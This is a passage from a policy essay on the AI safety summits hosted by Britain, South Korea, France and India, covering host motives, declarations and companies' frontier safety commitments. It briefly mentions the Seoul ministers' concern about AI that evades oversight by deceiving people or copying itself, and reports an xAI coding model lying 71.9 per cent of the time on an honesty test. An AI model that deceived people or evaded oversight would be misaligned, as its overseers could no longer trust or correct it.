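Sunak's later career has made some people more doubtful about what he believed in 2023. In November 2025 he told the journalist Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". By then he was also a senior adviser to Anthropic, a role that the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes as internal work without lobbying. But a job taken two years later is poor evidence of his earlier beliefs. He also changed his mind less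 than the quotation suggests. A week before Bletchley he was already saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and in 2025 he was still praising the voluntary testing that his government had set up.

### What Britain obtained

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. Clifford described it to MPs as the first shared statement on what frontier AI is, what risks it carries and how governments might work together on them. The declaration created no formal obligations. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) report in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that, two weeks before the summit, Sunak had been pressing other governments to call AI capable of "catastrophic harm". The text covered both catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, and harms to society.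 Clifford acknowledged that the organisers had to keep it "relatively high-level", as one would expect with so many signatories.

Britain kept tighter control of the part of the summit that mattered most to security. On the second day Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers from all the countries, including China, and they agreed to commission a scientific report under Bengio. Sunak chaired a separate session on testing AI models, for like-minded countries only, where nine AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". TIME could not establish how the deal differed, if at all, from the access that three of the companies had promised in June.

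Negotiations over that earlier promise had already shown the limits of British influence. Officials asked the companies for their models' weights, but the companies refused. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained neural network, and they are an AI company's most valuable asset. TIME reports that officials dropped the request, privately admitted it had been a mistake, and decided that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more.

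The most lasting result for the host was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched on the summit's last day by making the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, he called it a "global hub" that would test new models before and after release. It had partnerships with the United States and Singapore from the start, and the government promised to maintain the taskforce's funding level until the end of the decade. TIME reported that the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before public launch. The institute often did not disclose what it found or whether the companies acted on it.

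Britain had to share the role of hub with the United States. Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute the same week, inside the Department of Commerce, and the press said that Washington had upstaged its host. Martin thought this unfair and suggested that the British summit had pushed the United States to act. That may be right, though Washington also had its own reasons. The British institute began with around ten times the budget of the American one. But the United States had jurisdiction over most of the leading companies, and Biden's order required developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

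Britain had no such requirement. In June, Sunak had spoken of Britain as a home for AI safety regulation, but by November his government had a testing institute and no AI bill. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, told Mian that Britain was already behind the Americans in giving regulators directions on AI. Mian disagreed and said Britain was moving very quickly on safety.

Gill thought the results were at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier, but added that British influence might already have peaked. A later British government did change direction, as Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes. In 2023 the more immediate problem was that other countries would host the next two meetings.

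Bletchley left open many questions on which future hosts might take a different view. Clifford listed disagreements about open-source models, about whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and about what happens to countries that use AI without making it. Mian thought that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by going first. But when an MP asked whether the summits in South Korea and France would also focus on safety, Clifford replied, "It will be for the hosts." He added that both countries had agreed to host on the understanding that it was the AI safety summit.

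## South Korea in 2024: adding innovation and inclusion

South Korea kept safety on the agenda and added two themes. According to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, Wang Yun-jong of the presidential National Security Office told reporters on 20 May 2024, the day before the summit opened, that Britain's summit had focused on safety and that this one would "expand the agenda to include innovation and inclusivity". The organisers used "inclusivity" to mean sharing the benefits of AI fairly within and between countries.

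Joint hosting makes it harder to tell whose agenda the summit followed, but it also helps separate a host's interests from the mood of the time. South Korea and the UK dealt with the same guests in the same week, so a worldwide change of mood can't explain why they stressed different things.

### Two hosts, one summit

Yoon's office was already calling the Seoul meeting a "mini-summit" in November 2023. On 21 May 2024, he and Sunak chaired a video conference of leaders from ten countries and the EU. The heads of the United Nations and the OECD also joined, as did executives including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Lee Jae-yong of Samsung and Elon Musk. The next day, Michelle Donelan and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul. Korea was the sole host of the parallel AI Global Forum, which its foreign ministry organised for governments,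 companies, academics and civil society.

Korea had less freedom over the guest list than over the themes. A presidential official said China was absent from the leaders' session because the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the equivalent session at Bletchley, as The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* reports.

The two hosts described the summit differently. The UK government wrote beforehand that "discussions will focus on AI safety". In the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan called the agreements the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", while Lee promised to share successful examples of low-power AI chips. Yoon's office counted the wider agenda among the summit's achievements. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*, his officials argued that this agenda had made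 the AI summits the only leaders' forum for AI governance as a whole.

Britain doesn't seem to have resisted the change, since Sunak also wanted growth from AI. In a joint newspaper article, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon and Sunak put innovation first and wrote that governments could promote it by not regulating start-ups too heavily.

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They also supported creating more AI safety institutes and, in an annex, set out a plan for an international network of partners in safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China took part in their meeting but did not sign.

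The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces these texts, which show that Korea added themes without dropping any and that safety lost little prominence. The ministers gave safety six numbered paragraphs, against four for innovation and three for inclusivity. They named two severe risks: AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed, for the first time, to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to follow before the French summit. Critics complained that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint. But on frontier safety the ministers went further in Seoul than they had at Bletchley.

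The ministers thanked the co-chairs for their work "on the agendas of safety, and sustainability and resilience", but did not say which host led which agenda. Britain probably led on safety and Korea on sustainability, judging by what Donelan and Lee each stressed.

### What Korea stood to gain

Korean officials were unusually open about the industry motive. On 9 April 2024, Yoon announced a plan to invest 9.4 trillion won ($6.94 billion) in AI by 2027. He wanted Korea to become one of the top three countries in AI technology, including chips. Semiconductors made up nearly a fifth of Korean exports in March, according to BusinessLIVE's *South Korea to invest almost $7bn in AI* (2024).

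Sixteen days later, a presidential council approved a plan for making Korea one of the three leading AI powers. The Office of the President's summary, *Leap to Global Top 3 in AI*, lists "the successful hosting of the AI Seoul Summit" as a way to "solidify Korea's global leadership in AI". On the eve of the summit, Park Sang-wook, Yoon's chief adviser on science and technology, told reporters that it would help Korea "advance as an AI G3 country". No British official had connected the Bletchley summit to an economic ranking so directly.

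The dates weaken this evidence a little, because the organisers may well have chosen the themes before April. "Innovation" is also a word that almost any host might have added. The passage on low-power chips is stronger evidence. The April plan included nine technology projects, among them low-power AI models, a low-power Korean processor, and memory chips that carry out AI calculations themselves to save electricity. Korean companies already dominated memory chips. Four weeks later, ministers from 27 countries encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* describes the ministers' statement as incorporating Korea's vision of energy-efficient semiconductors. Britain seems very unlikely to have asked for that phrase. It shows that the host could insert something for its own industry,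 but one phrase in a long document doesn't show that industry determined the whole agenda.

The summit also placed Korean companies alongside leading foreign AI developers. Samsung and Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, took part in the leaders' session and signed the same safety commitments as Google and OpenAI. Fourteen companies agreed to a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge on responsible development and fair access to the benefits of AI.

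Yoon's brand motive predated the Seoul summit. In September 2023, two months before Bletchley, his government published a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Yoon recalled in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that he had also called for new digital rules at the UN General Assembly, New York University and the Sorbonne. He presented the five principles to the other leaders at Bletchley and offered to host an AI Global Forum, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*.

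Safety and innovation appear in both lists, and inclusivity is close to fairness and solidarity. This overlap is the best evidence that Korea's own priorities shaped the themes, since Yoon had published his principles before any AI summit had been held. His government was also hosting other international meetings. In his *Opening Remarks* to the Global Forum, foreign minister Cho Tae-yul (2024) mentioned a Summit for Democracy that Korea had co-hosted in March and a conference on military AI that it would host in September. He presented Korea as a country that could align these competing initiatives.

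The electoral motive looks weak. Yoon's party lost the parliamentary election on 10 April 2024, six weeks before the summit, and he could not run again because Korean presidents serve a single term. Governments had agreed at Bletchley to meet in Korea in May, so Yoon did not time the summit to help his party. The chip investment is more likely to have been electioneering, because he announced it the day before the vote.

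Yoon may still have hoped to look like a statesman after a bad defeat. He also needed the opposition's votes in parliament, where a draft AI law had failed before the summit (one passed that December). The Asia Pacific Foundation thought that failure cast doubt on his promise to reach the top three. But an evening video conference about AI governance seems unlikely to win back voters. Korea also kept pressing its case when Yoon had little left to gain. In February 2025, two months after parliament impeached him for declaring martial law, his science minister talked in Paris about AI's power consumption, as The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* reports.

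### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The best-known result of the Seoul summit owed more to Britain than to South Korea. At Bletchley, Sunak had persuaded companies to let governments test their models. In Seoul, the British and South Korean governments asked companies to decide in advance which risks they would refuse to take. Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea to policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so the request mostly extended the leading companies' practice to the rest of the industry.

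Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later: Magic, Nvidia, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

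AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, contains eight numbered commitments. The central ones concern thresholds. Each company promised to:

- assess the severe risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which those risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how it chose them
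- check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is close to doing so
- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them
- in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this by the French summit in February 2025. They could take advice on thresholds from their home governments but made the final choice themselves. Nobody could penalise them for breaking the agreement, and they could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

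Many companies missed the deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen had failed to fulfil every component by 10 February 2025. It gave its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic. But the deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks, more than half of which had appeared that year.

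Progress then more or less stopped. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories have published frameworks. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight companies that had not honoured the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credited Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with a published framework, but the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none. Mistral didn't have one either.

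Publishing a framework is also the easier part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its Seoul commitments. But all 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which is central to what they had promised. The paper also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, although the Seoul text required them to give reasons.

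Even a precise threshold may not stop a release. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model.

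The promise to stop has fared worst. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's change is not in dispute, and it is difficult to reconcile with the commitments the companies signed in Seoul, which did not make stopping conditional on what competitors did.

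The frameworks have had some legal effect. California now requires large AI developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to submit one to regulators. But companies still write most of the contents. In September 2026 six American companies, all Seoul signatories, signed another set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*.

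Britain and Korea had little means of enforcing the original promise. It fell due at a summit that neither of them was running.

### Before Trump and DeepSeek

The Seoul agenda widened in May 2024. Donald Trump won the American presidency that November, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. Both events gave governments reasons to talk less about risk and more about competition, but neither can have influenced Seoul. The timing supports the host-interest explanation, because Korea had published similar principles before it became a host.

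But governments and campaigners had also been asking for a broader agenda well before Seoul. Kamala Harris called for attention to the full range of AI risks during the Bletchley summit. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on using safe AI for sustainable development, which the leaders in Seoul welcomed in their declaration. A series of public events called the AI Fringe ran alongside the Seoul summit. According to *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, many panellists there were pleased that the organisers had removed "safety" from the summit's name.

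Korea did not have to push its themes on unwilling participants, and another host might have broadened the agenda too. But much of the demand for a broader agenda came from people who wanted more attention to harms AI was already causing. They were still worried about AI, which doesn't fit the global-mood explanation. Korea's talk of innovation and top-three status also went beyond what they had asked for. Outside pressure can explain why the agenda broadened, but Korean interests better explain its attention to industry and low-power chips.

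France, the next host, was planning a larger change. By the time of the Seoul summit, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris.

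## France in 2025: investment and public-interest AI

France settled the name and breadth of its summit well before the American election of November 2024. On 21 May, leaders at the Seoul summit declared that they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. In June, working groups began preparing results for Paris on five themes. Donald Trump's victory and DeepSeek's R1 model both came later, so neither can explain why safety became one of five themes.

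The large investment announcements need a separate explanation because they came in the last weeks before the meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025, when Trump was already in office.

### The five themes

The earliest detailed list of the summit's themes appears in *Introduction to French AI Policy*, published around the French parliamentary election in summer 2024. It is an overview by a member of France's small AI safety community who had worked with the government since January. The themes were AI for good, the AI "ecosystem", security and safety, global governance, and the workforce, each with its own envoy. The envoy for the ecosystem ran Station F, and the envoy for security and safety was a former head of the national cybersecurity agency.

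On 26 November, the French government's note to the EU Council listed the five themes in their final form. The subjects had hardly changed since the summer, but "security and safety" had become "trust". The note appeared three weeks after Trump's victory, so his election could in theory have influenced that change, but it can't have influenced the decision to have five themes, which came earlier.

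Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained why its name referred to "action" rather than "safety" in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July. "Safety", she said, "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so discouraged people from taking the initiative. She said "action" meant that governments would produce something concrete instead of adding voluntary commitments at each summit. She thought frontier models meant little to ordinary citizens, who would rather hear how AI could help detect cancer or improve schools.

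The Council note shows how far France had moved from Britain's agenda. Its list of legitimate concerns includes malicious use, as well as misinformation and bias, which Britain had left to other forums. It doesn't mention loss of control, a central subject at Bletchley.

### The AI commission and Mistral

Many of the ideas behind the French agenda came from a government commission on generative AI that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up in September 2023. Bouverot co-chaired it with the economist Philippe Aghion. The members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral. In March 2024 the commission gave Macron 25 recommendations on making France competitive in AI. It compared fears about AI to earlier fears about electricity and trains, and described the effort to keep up with the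 United States as "a race against time".

The commission also objected to the focus on frontier safety on political grounds. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, explains that its members suspected talk of extreme risks was helping to justify rules that would keep new companies out of a market where most existing companies were American. One of their examples was an American order requiring cloud providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission called the order an attempt to slow foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination.

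The commission's views are some of the best evidence for the industry motive at any of the summits, because it published them before France announced its themes and one of its chairs then organised the summit. Britain and the United States, which had led the push for attention to frontier risks, would probably not have based a summit on the same complaint.

France had already defended Mistral's interests in Brussels. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) recounts that France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the EU's AI Act, and that supporters of the change argued the law could be lethal for Mistral and other promising European companies. France pushed for amendments and eventually voted for the act. Another summit about the dangers of the most powerful models would have drawn attention to the kind of system Mistral was trying to build.

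*Introduction to French AI Policy* gives a less calculating explanation, that French officials were open to arguments about AI safety but barely anybody had presented them. The French AI safety community had about 20 people. Sunak had taken advice from Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, while Macron's commission included Mensch and LeCun, both well-known sceptics about catastrophic risk. If this explanation is right, advice may have mattered as much as interests, though the two are hard to separate in France because some advisers had money or careers in AI companies.

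Electricity was the other industrial interest. On 5 February 2025, Bouverot told the French parliament's foreign affairs committee that France's largely carbon-free power supply was an advantage for training AI models, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). Most of that power is nuclear. France had made "sustainable AI" one of its three priorities for the summit, and 91 partners joined a coalition on AI's environmental impact. The theme suited France much as low-power chips had suited South Korea. But it is weaker evidence of national interest than the commission's complaint, because a host without nuclear power could easily have chosen the same theme.

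### A third way, and a fund to go with it

Macron has long argued that Europe should follow a "third way", separate from the United States and China. Pouget traces Macron's support for open AI development to at least 2018. In May 2024, France issued a joint declaration with China on AI governance while it was courting American investors and needed American chips. Neuillé connects this to Macron's habit of pursuing conflicting aims "en même temps" (at the same time).

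French officials were open about wanting prestige. In the summit's press kit, Bouverot wrote that Paris, France and Europe would be the centre of the world's attention six months after the Olympic Games. The French foreign ministry introduced the event with a list of national strengths, including 600 AI start-ups and France's membership of every major international AI initiative.

The clearest product of the brand motive was Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI. In July 2024, Bouverot had already described public-interest AI as the summit's main result. She wanted to help countries without strong technology industries get computing power, data and training, and said people she met around the world kept asking for this. By February 2025, the plan was for a foundation to support databases and open-source tools.

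According to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, Current AI began with $400 million. A few days earlier, the chairman of the parliamentary committee had said that Bouverot had recently spoken of €2.5 billion over five years. The initial sum was substantial for a public-interest project but only about 15 per cent of that amount.

The summit declaration also announced a public-interest AI platform with nine founding countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Neither the United States nor China was a founder, so France had assembled something like a third way between them, at least in this small project.

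The fund is poor evidence for choosing between the brand and industry motives because it could serve both. A host that cared only about investment would have had little reason to spend a year on it, but open-source AI also suited French companies such as Mistral. Bouverot told the committee that DeepSeek's success showed how open source could give newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete. Pouget had warned the previous summer that France would need to convince other countries that its concern for openness was genuine and not just a way to protect its own champions.

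### What India's co-chairing changed

India joined too late to have designed the agenda. The Council note of November 2024 describes the envoys, the steering committee and the programme without mentioning a co-chair, and France announced India's role as co-chair only in January 2025. By then the working groups had spent about six months on the five themes. Bouverot had also promised to include poorer countries the previous July, before India joined.

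India's role as co-chair added credibility. Neuillé saw it as a way to raise the standing of emerging countries in AI policy, and an appeal on their behalf sounds more convincing when a country outside the rich world helps make it. The arrangement also served French diplomacy. Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) describes closer technological ties with India as a key part of Macron's effort to depend less on the United States and China. Co-chairing also gave Narendra Modi, who offered in Paris to host the next summit, useful practice.

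France shared the hosting less than South Korea had in Seoul, where Britain helped run the summit and brought its own plan for company commitments. The Paris themes are therefore better evidence of the main host's preferences than the Seoul themes.

### The €109 billion

Macron's interest in AI investment predates the investment drive of early 2025. Davies (2024) reported in *Macron announces new investments in tech* that on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul leaders' session, Macron told technology executives and politicians at the Élysée Palace that the "city of lights" would become the city of artificial intelligence. At the time, he spoke of a battle in five areas: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. CSIS took this as a clue to the Paris summit's agenda.

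The official themes included neither infrastructure nor investment, and the Council note set no investment target. France added most of the commercial programme around those themes. In January 2025, La French Tech's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) announced the Business Day at Station F as part of the official programme.

On 21 January, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure over four years. On 6 February, Macron and the president of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, signed an agreement that included a data-centre campus in France with up to one gigawatt of capacity, as Fortune (2025) reported. On the television channel TF1 just before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion ($112.6 billion) of private investment. He called it "the equivalent for France" of Stargate, according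 to Evertiq. Relative to population, he was about right, since the sums came to roughly $1,650 per person in France and $1,500 in the United States.

The €109 billion total was imprecise, since the largest pledge, from the United Arab Emirates, was for between €30 billion and €50 billion. The Canadian investment company Brookfield promised €20 billion, of which up to €15 billion would go into data centres through its subsidiary Data4, according to Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*. The French telecoms company Iliad promised €3 billion. Other pledges came from American and Canadian funds and French firms such as Orange and Thales. The investors were to spend the money in the "coming years", so the total represented planned spending with no common deadline.

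By mid-2026 the results were mixed. MGX, the Emirati fund behind the campus, had doubled its planned capacity to three gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud-computing start-up, had abandoned a €10 billion supercomputing project it pledged in 2025. Brookfield did not expect its site in northern France to receive power until 2029, according to the Financial Times' *France’s €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron’s tech ambitions*. France had about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in total at the end of 2025, and one operator said a grid connection could take eight years.

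The government was more optimistic, claiming in its press kit for Choose France (2026), the annual investment event that Macron hosts at Versailles, that the summit's announcements were taking shape. In the written question *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, member of parliament Antoine Valentin contrasted the €109 billion with the state auditor's criticism of the national AI strategy. Neither the Financial Times nor Energy Connects gives a total for what investors have spent or built, and the delays suggest that most of the large sites are still years from full operation.

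The figure is also easy to confuse with the further €110 billion that investors pledged around the Choose France event in June 2026, including €75 billion from the Japanese company SoftBank. That second round shows that France didn't need an AI summit to announce data centres. The summit gave Macron a larger audience for the first round, when Stargate had made European governments anxious to show that they could compete.

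The pledges did not solve Mistral's problem either. In November 2026, Macron called for a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, with some European capacity reserved for European companies. He said this would let Mistral "stay in the competition" (Njeh, 2026, *Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*). Attracting foreign money and promoting a national AI company turned out to be partly separate tasks.

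### Macron's legacy

The ordinary electoral motive hardly applies to Macron, because French law bars him from a third term in 2027. His camp lost the snap parliamentary election of summer 2024, and the government that followed fell in December. He could still gain authority or a legacy from the summit.

According to Energy Connects, Macron's tax cuts and labour-market reforms halted when he lost his majority, and AI became central to his economic story. A president without a majority can still receive foreign leaders and negotiate with investors. Macron negotiated the Emirati pledge himself and announced the total on French television so that voters would hear about it from him.

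Macron's weakness at home cannot explain the summit's themes, because he had offered to host in November 2023 and had chosen the summit's name by May 2024, before he called the election. That weakness may have made the investment announcements more valuable to him, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Energy Connects article appeared 16 months after the summit, when its reporters already knew how much of his remaining programme depended on AI.

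### Consultation or showcase?

The organisers could fairly say they were answering criticism of the earlier summits. Bouverot wanted a conversation that was not just for the "happy few". IFOW, a British institute that studies work, welcomed the broader agenda after Seoul and was especially pleased that France would discuss jobs. A member of the steering committee, writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, defended both the themes and the process, citing regular working groups and open calls for ideas.

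The French presidency also supported a public consultation, which *AI and Democracy* (2024) announced. From 18 September to 15 November, anyone could propose ideas and vote on them in French or English, while academics and civil society groups could submit longer contributions. The organisers were to receive a summary in December. But the government had settled the five themes months earlier, and it gave other EU governments a list of three likely main results only 11 days after the consultation closed. The public could still have influenced the details, but probably not the agenda.

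In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Konstantinos Komaitis harshly criticized participation at the summit, writing that civil society groups had found it extremely difficult to get in. The Council note had promised a first day on which governments, companies and campaigners would mingle, but Komaitis reported that governments did not deal directly with the others that day, met behind closed doors on the second and wrote the declaration alone. He compared hosting an AI summit to hosting the Olympics, which countries seek out of pride although they rarely recover the cost.

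Bouverot told parliament that access was limited partly because the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall where the summit took place, couldn't hold everyone who wanted to come. But she also told the committee that the summit was an opportunity to promote French solutions and companies, and that it had a clear economic aim of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. There is therefore little dispute that the summit was a showcase for France. How much this took away from its other aims remains open, but Current AI is evidence that it did not displace them entirely.

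Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said that the worldwide conversation had already moved on from what she called a science-fiction moment in 2023. She did not accept that France had changed the subject by itself. Her view is the global-mood explanation, though it was also a convenient one for a summit organiser to give.

### The declaration and the two refusals

France got its themes into the summit's final declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), which has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation, the future of work, sustainability and international coordination. "Safe" and "secure" are two of the seven adjectives it uses to describe what AI should be. Under innovation, the signatories called for "avoiding market concentration", which had been one of the French commission's main concerns in March 2024.

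China and India were among the 61 signatories. China had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so on this point France did better than the previous hosts.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticised European technology rules, and said his government would keep American AI the "gold standard". He also advised other countries against depending on technology from authoritarian states, clearly meaning China.

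Much of this was close to what the French had been saying about risk since 2024, but the two countries didn't reach an agreement. France wanted to talk about opportunity partly so that other countries could depend less on American companies, while Vance wanted them to buy American technology and regulate it less. Both sides were enthusiastic about growth but still disagreed about a lot, including the references to inclusivity and the environment that the Americans reportedly disliked.

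Trump's election probably affected who signed the Paris statement more than it affected the summit's agenda. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and had shown more interest than Trump's in inclusion and multilateral work. It might have signed the Paris statement too, although it would hardly have welcomed the clause on market concentration.

Britain, by contrast, had wanted more on national security, which France had deliberately given less attention. Stronger language on security might have won over Britain without satisfying the United States. Cutting the passages on inclusion might have pleased the United States but let down the poorer countries that France and India had promised to represent.

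Some observers thought the missing signatures were a minor matter. eTrade for all published a defence of the summit which conceded that the statement was more modest than those from Bletchley and Seoul, but argued that Paris had clarified the debate and marked an important shift in how the world approaches AI. That view is reasonable for the programme but less convincing on governance, because France had hoped to build an international consensus and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had declined to join it.

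## India in 2026: development, home-grown AI and leadership of poorer countries

The United States and Britain, which had not signed the declaration at France's summit, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, as did China and Russia. The number of endorsers reached 91 within three days of the summit's end. The declaration does not mention frontier AI.

Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser of the summit, was also chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) describes the mission as a 103.7-billion-rupee (roughly $1.1 billion) government programme for computing capacity, data and "sovereign AI models". The week before the summit, Singh told Transformer that it had three goals: having countries discuss how to use AI to "empower people [and] promote innovation", "projecting India as the service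 provider for AI for the whole world", and promoting "democratizing access to compute, datasets, and algorithms", particularly for poorer countries.

Almost any host could have spoken of empowering people, but the promise of wider access fits India's claim to speak for developing countries.

### Seven working groups and a trade fair

*India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper from a defence-studies institute in New Delhi, lists the Indian chair and foreign co-chairs of each working group.

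| Working group | Indian chair | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Chairman of the national council for technical education | Philippines, Rwanda |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Secretary of the department for people with disabilities | Nigeria, Switzerland |
| Safe and trusted AI | Head of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Brazil, Japan |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Secretary of the power ministry | France |
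| Science | Secretary of the science and technology department | Canada, Singapore |
| Democratising AI resources | Secretary of the statistics ministry | Egypt, Kenya |
| Economic growth and social good | Distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, a government policy body | Indonesia, Netherlands |

Seven of the 13 co-chairing countries were developing countries, and none was the United States, China or Britain. Some co-chairs could pursue their own interests. France, for example, had made sustainable AI a priority in Paris and was the only co-chair of the group on energy-efficient AI.

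The safety group was the only one led by the head of a university department, while senior civil servants led four of the others. That may reflect the technical nature of the subject as much as its rank among the summit's priorities. The group planned to produce a shared collection of testing tools, called the Trusted AI Commons, and a "global governance framework for AI". The final declaration includes the commons, but the only other product it mentions alongside it is a "voluntary guidance note".

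Most people who came to the New Delhi summit saw an exhibition. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and estimates attendance at 300,000. The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than 500,000 visitors, and a later official statement, reported in The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India*, gave about 600,000. Some of the gap may come from counting visits instead of people. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the ministry, said that opening the summit to the public was a deliberate effort to democratise it.

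The programme also included safety. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest edition of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026) describes a session on international safety coordination, where ministers and experts discussed how developing countries could help set safety standards.

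### What the governments signed

The declaration has one section for each working group. Its promises are weak even for a voluntary text. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the version published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). On access to AI resources, for example, the endorsers only "take note of" a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.

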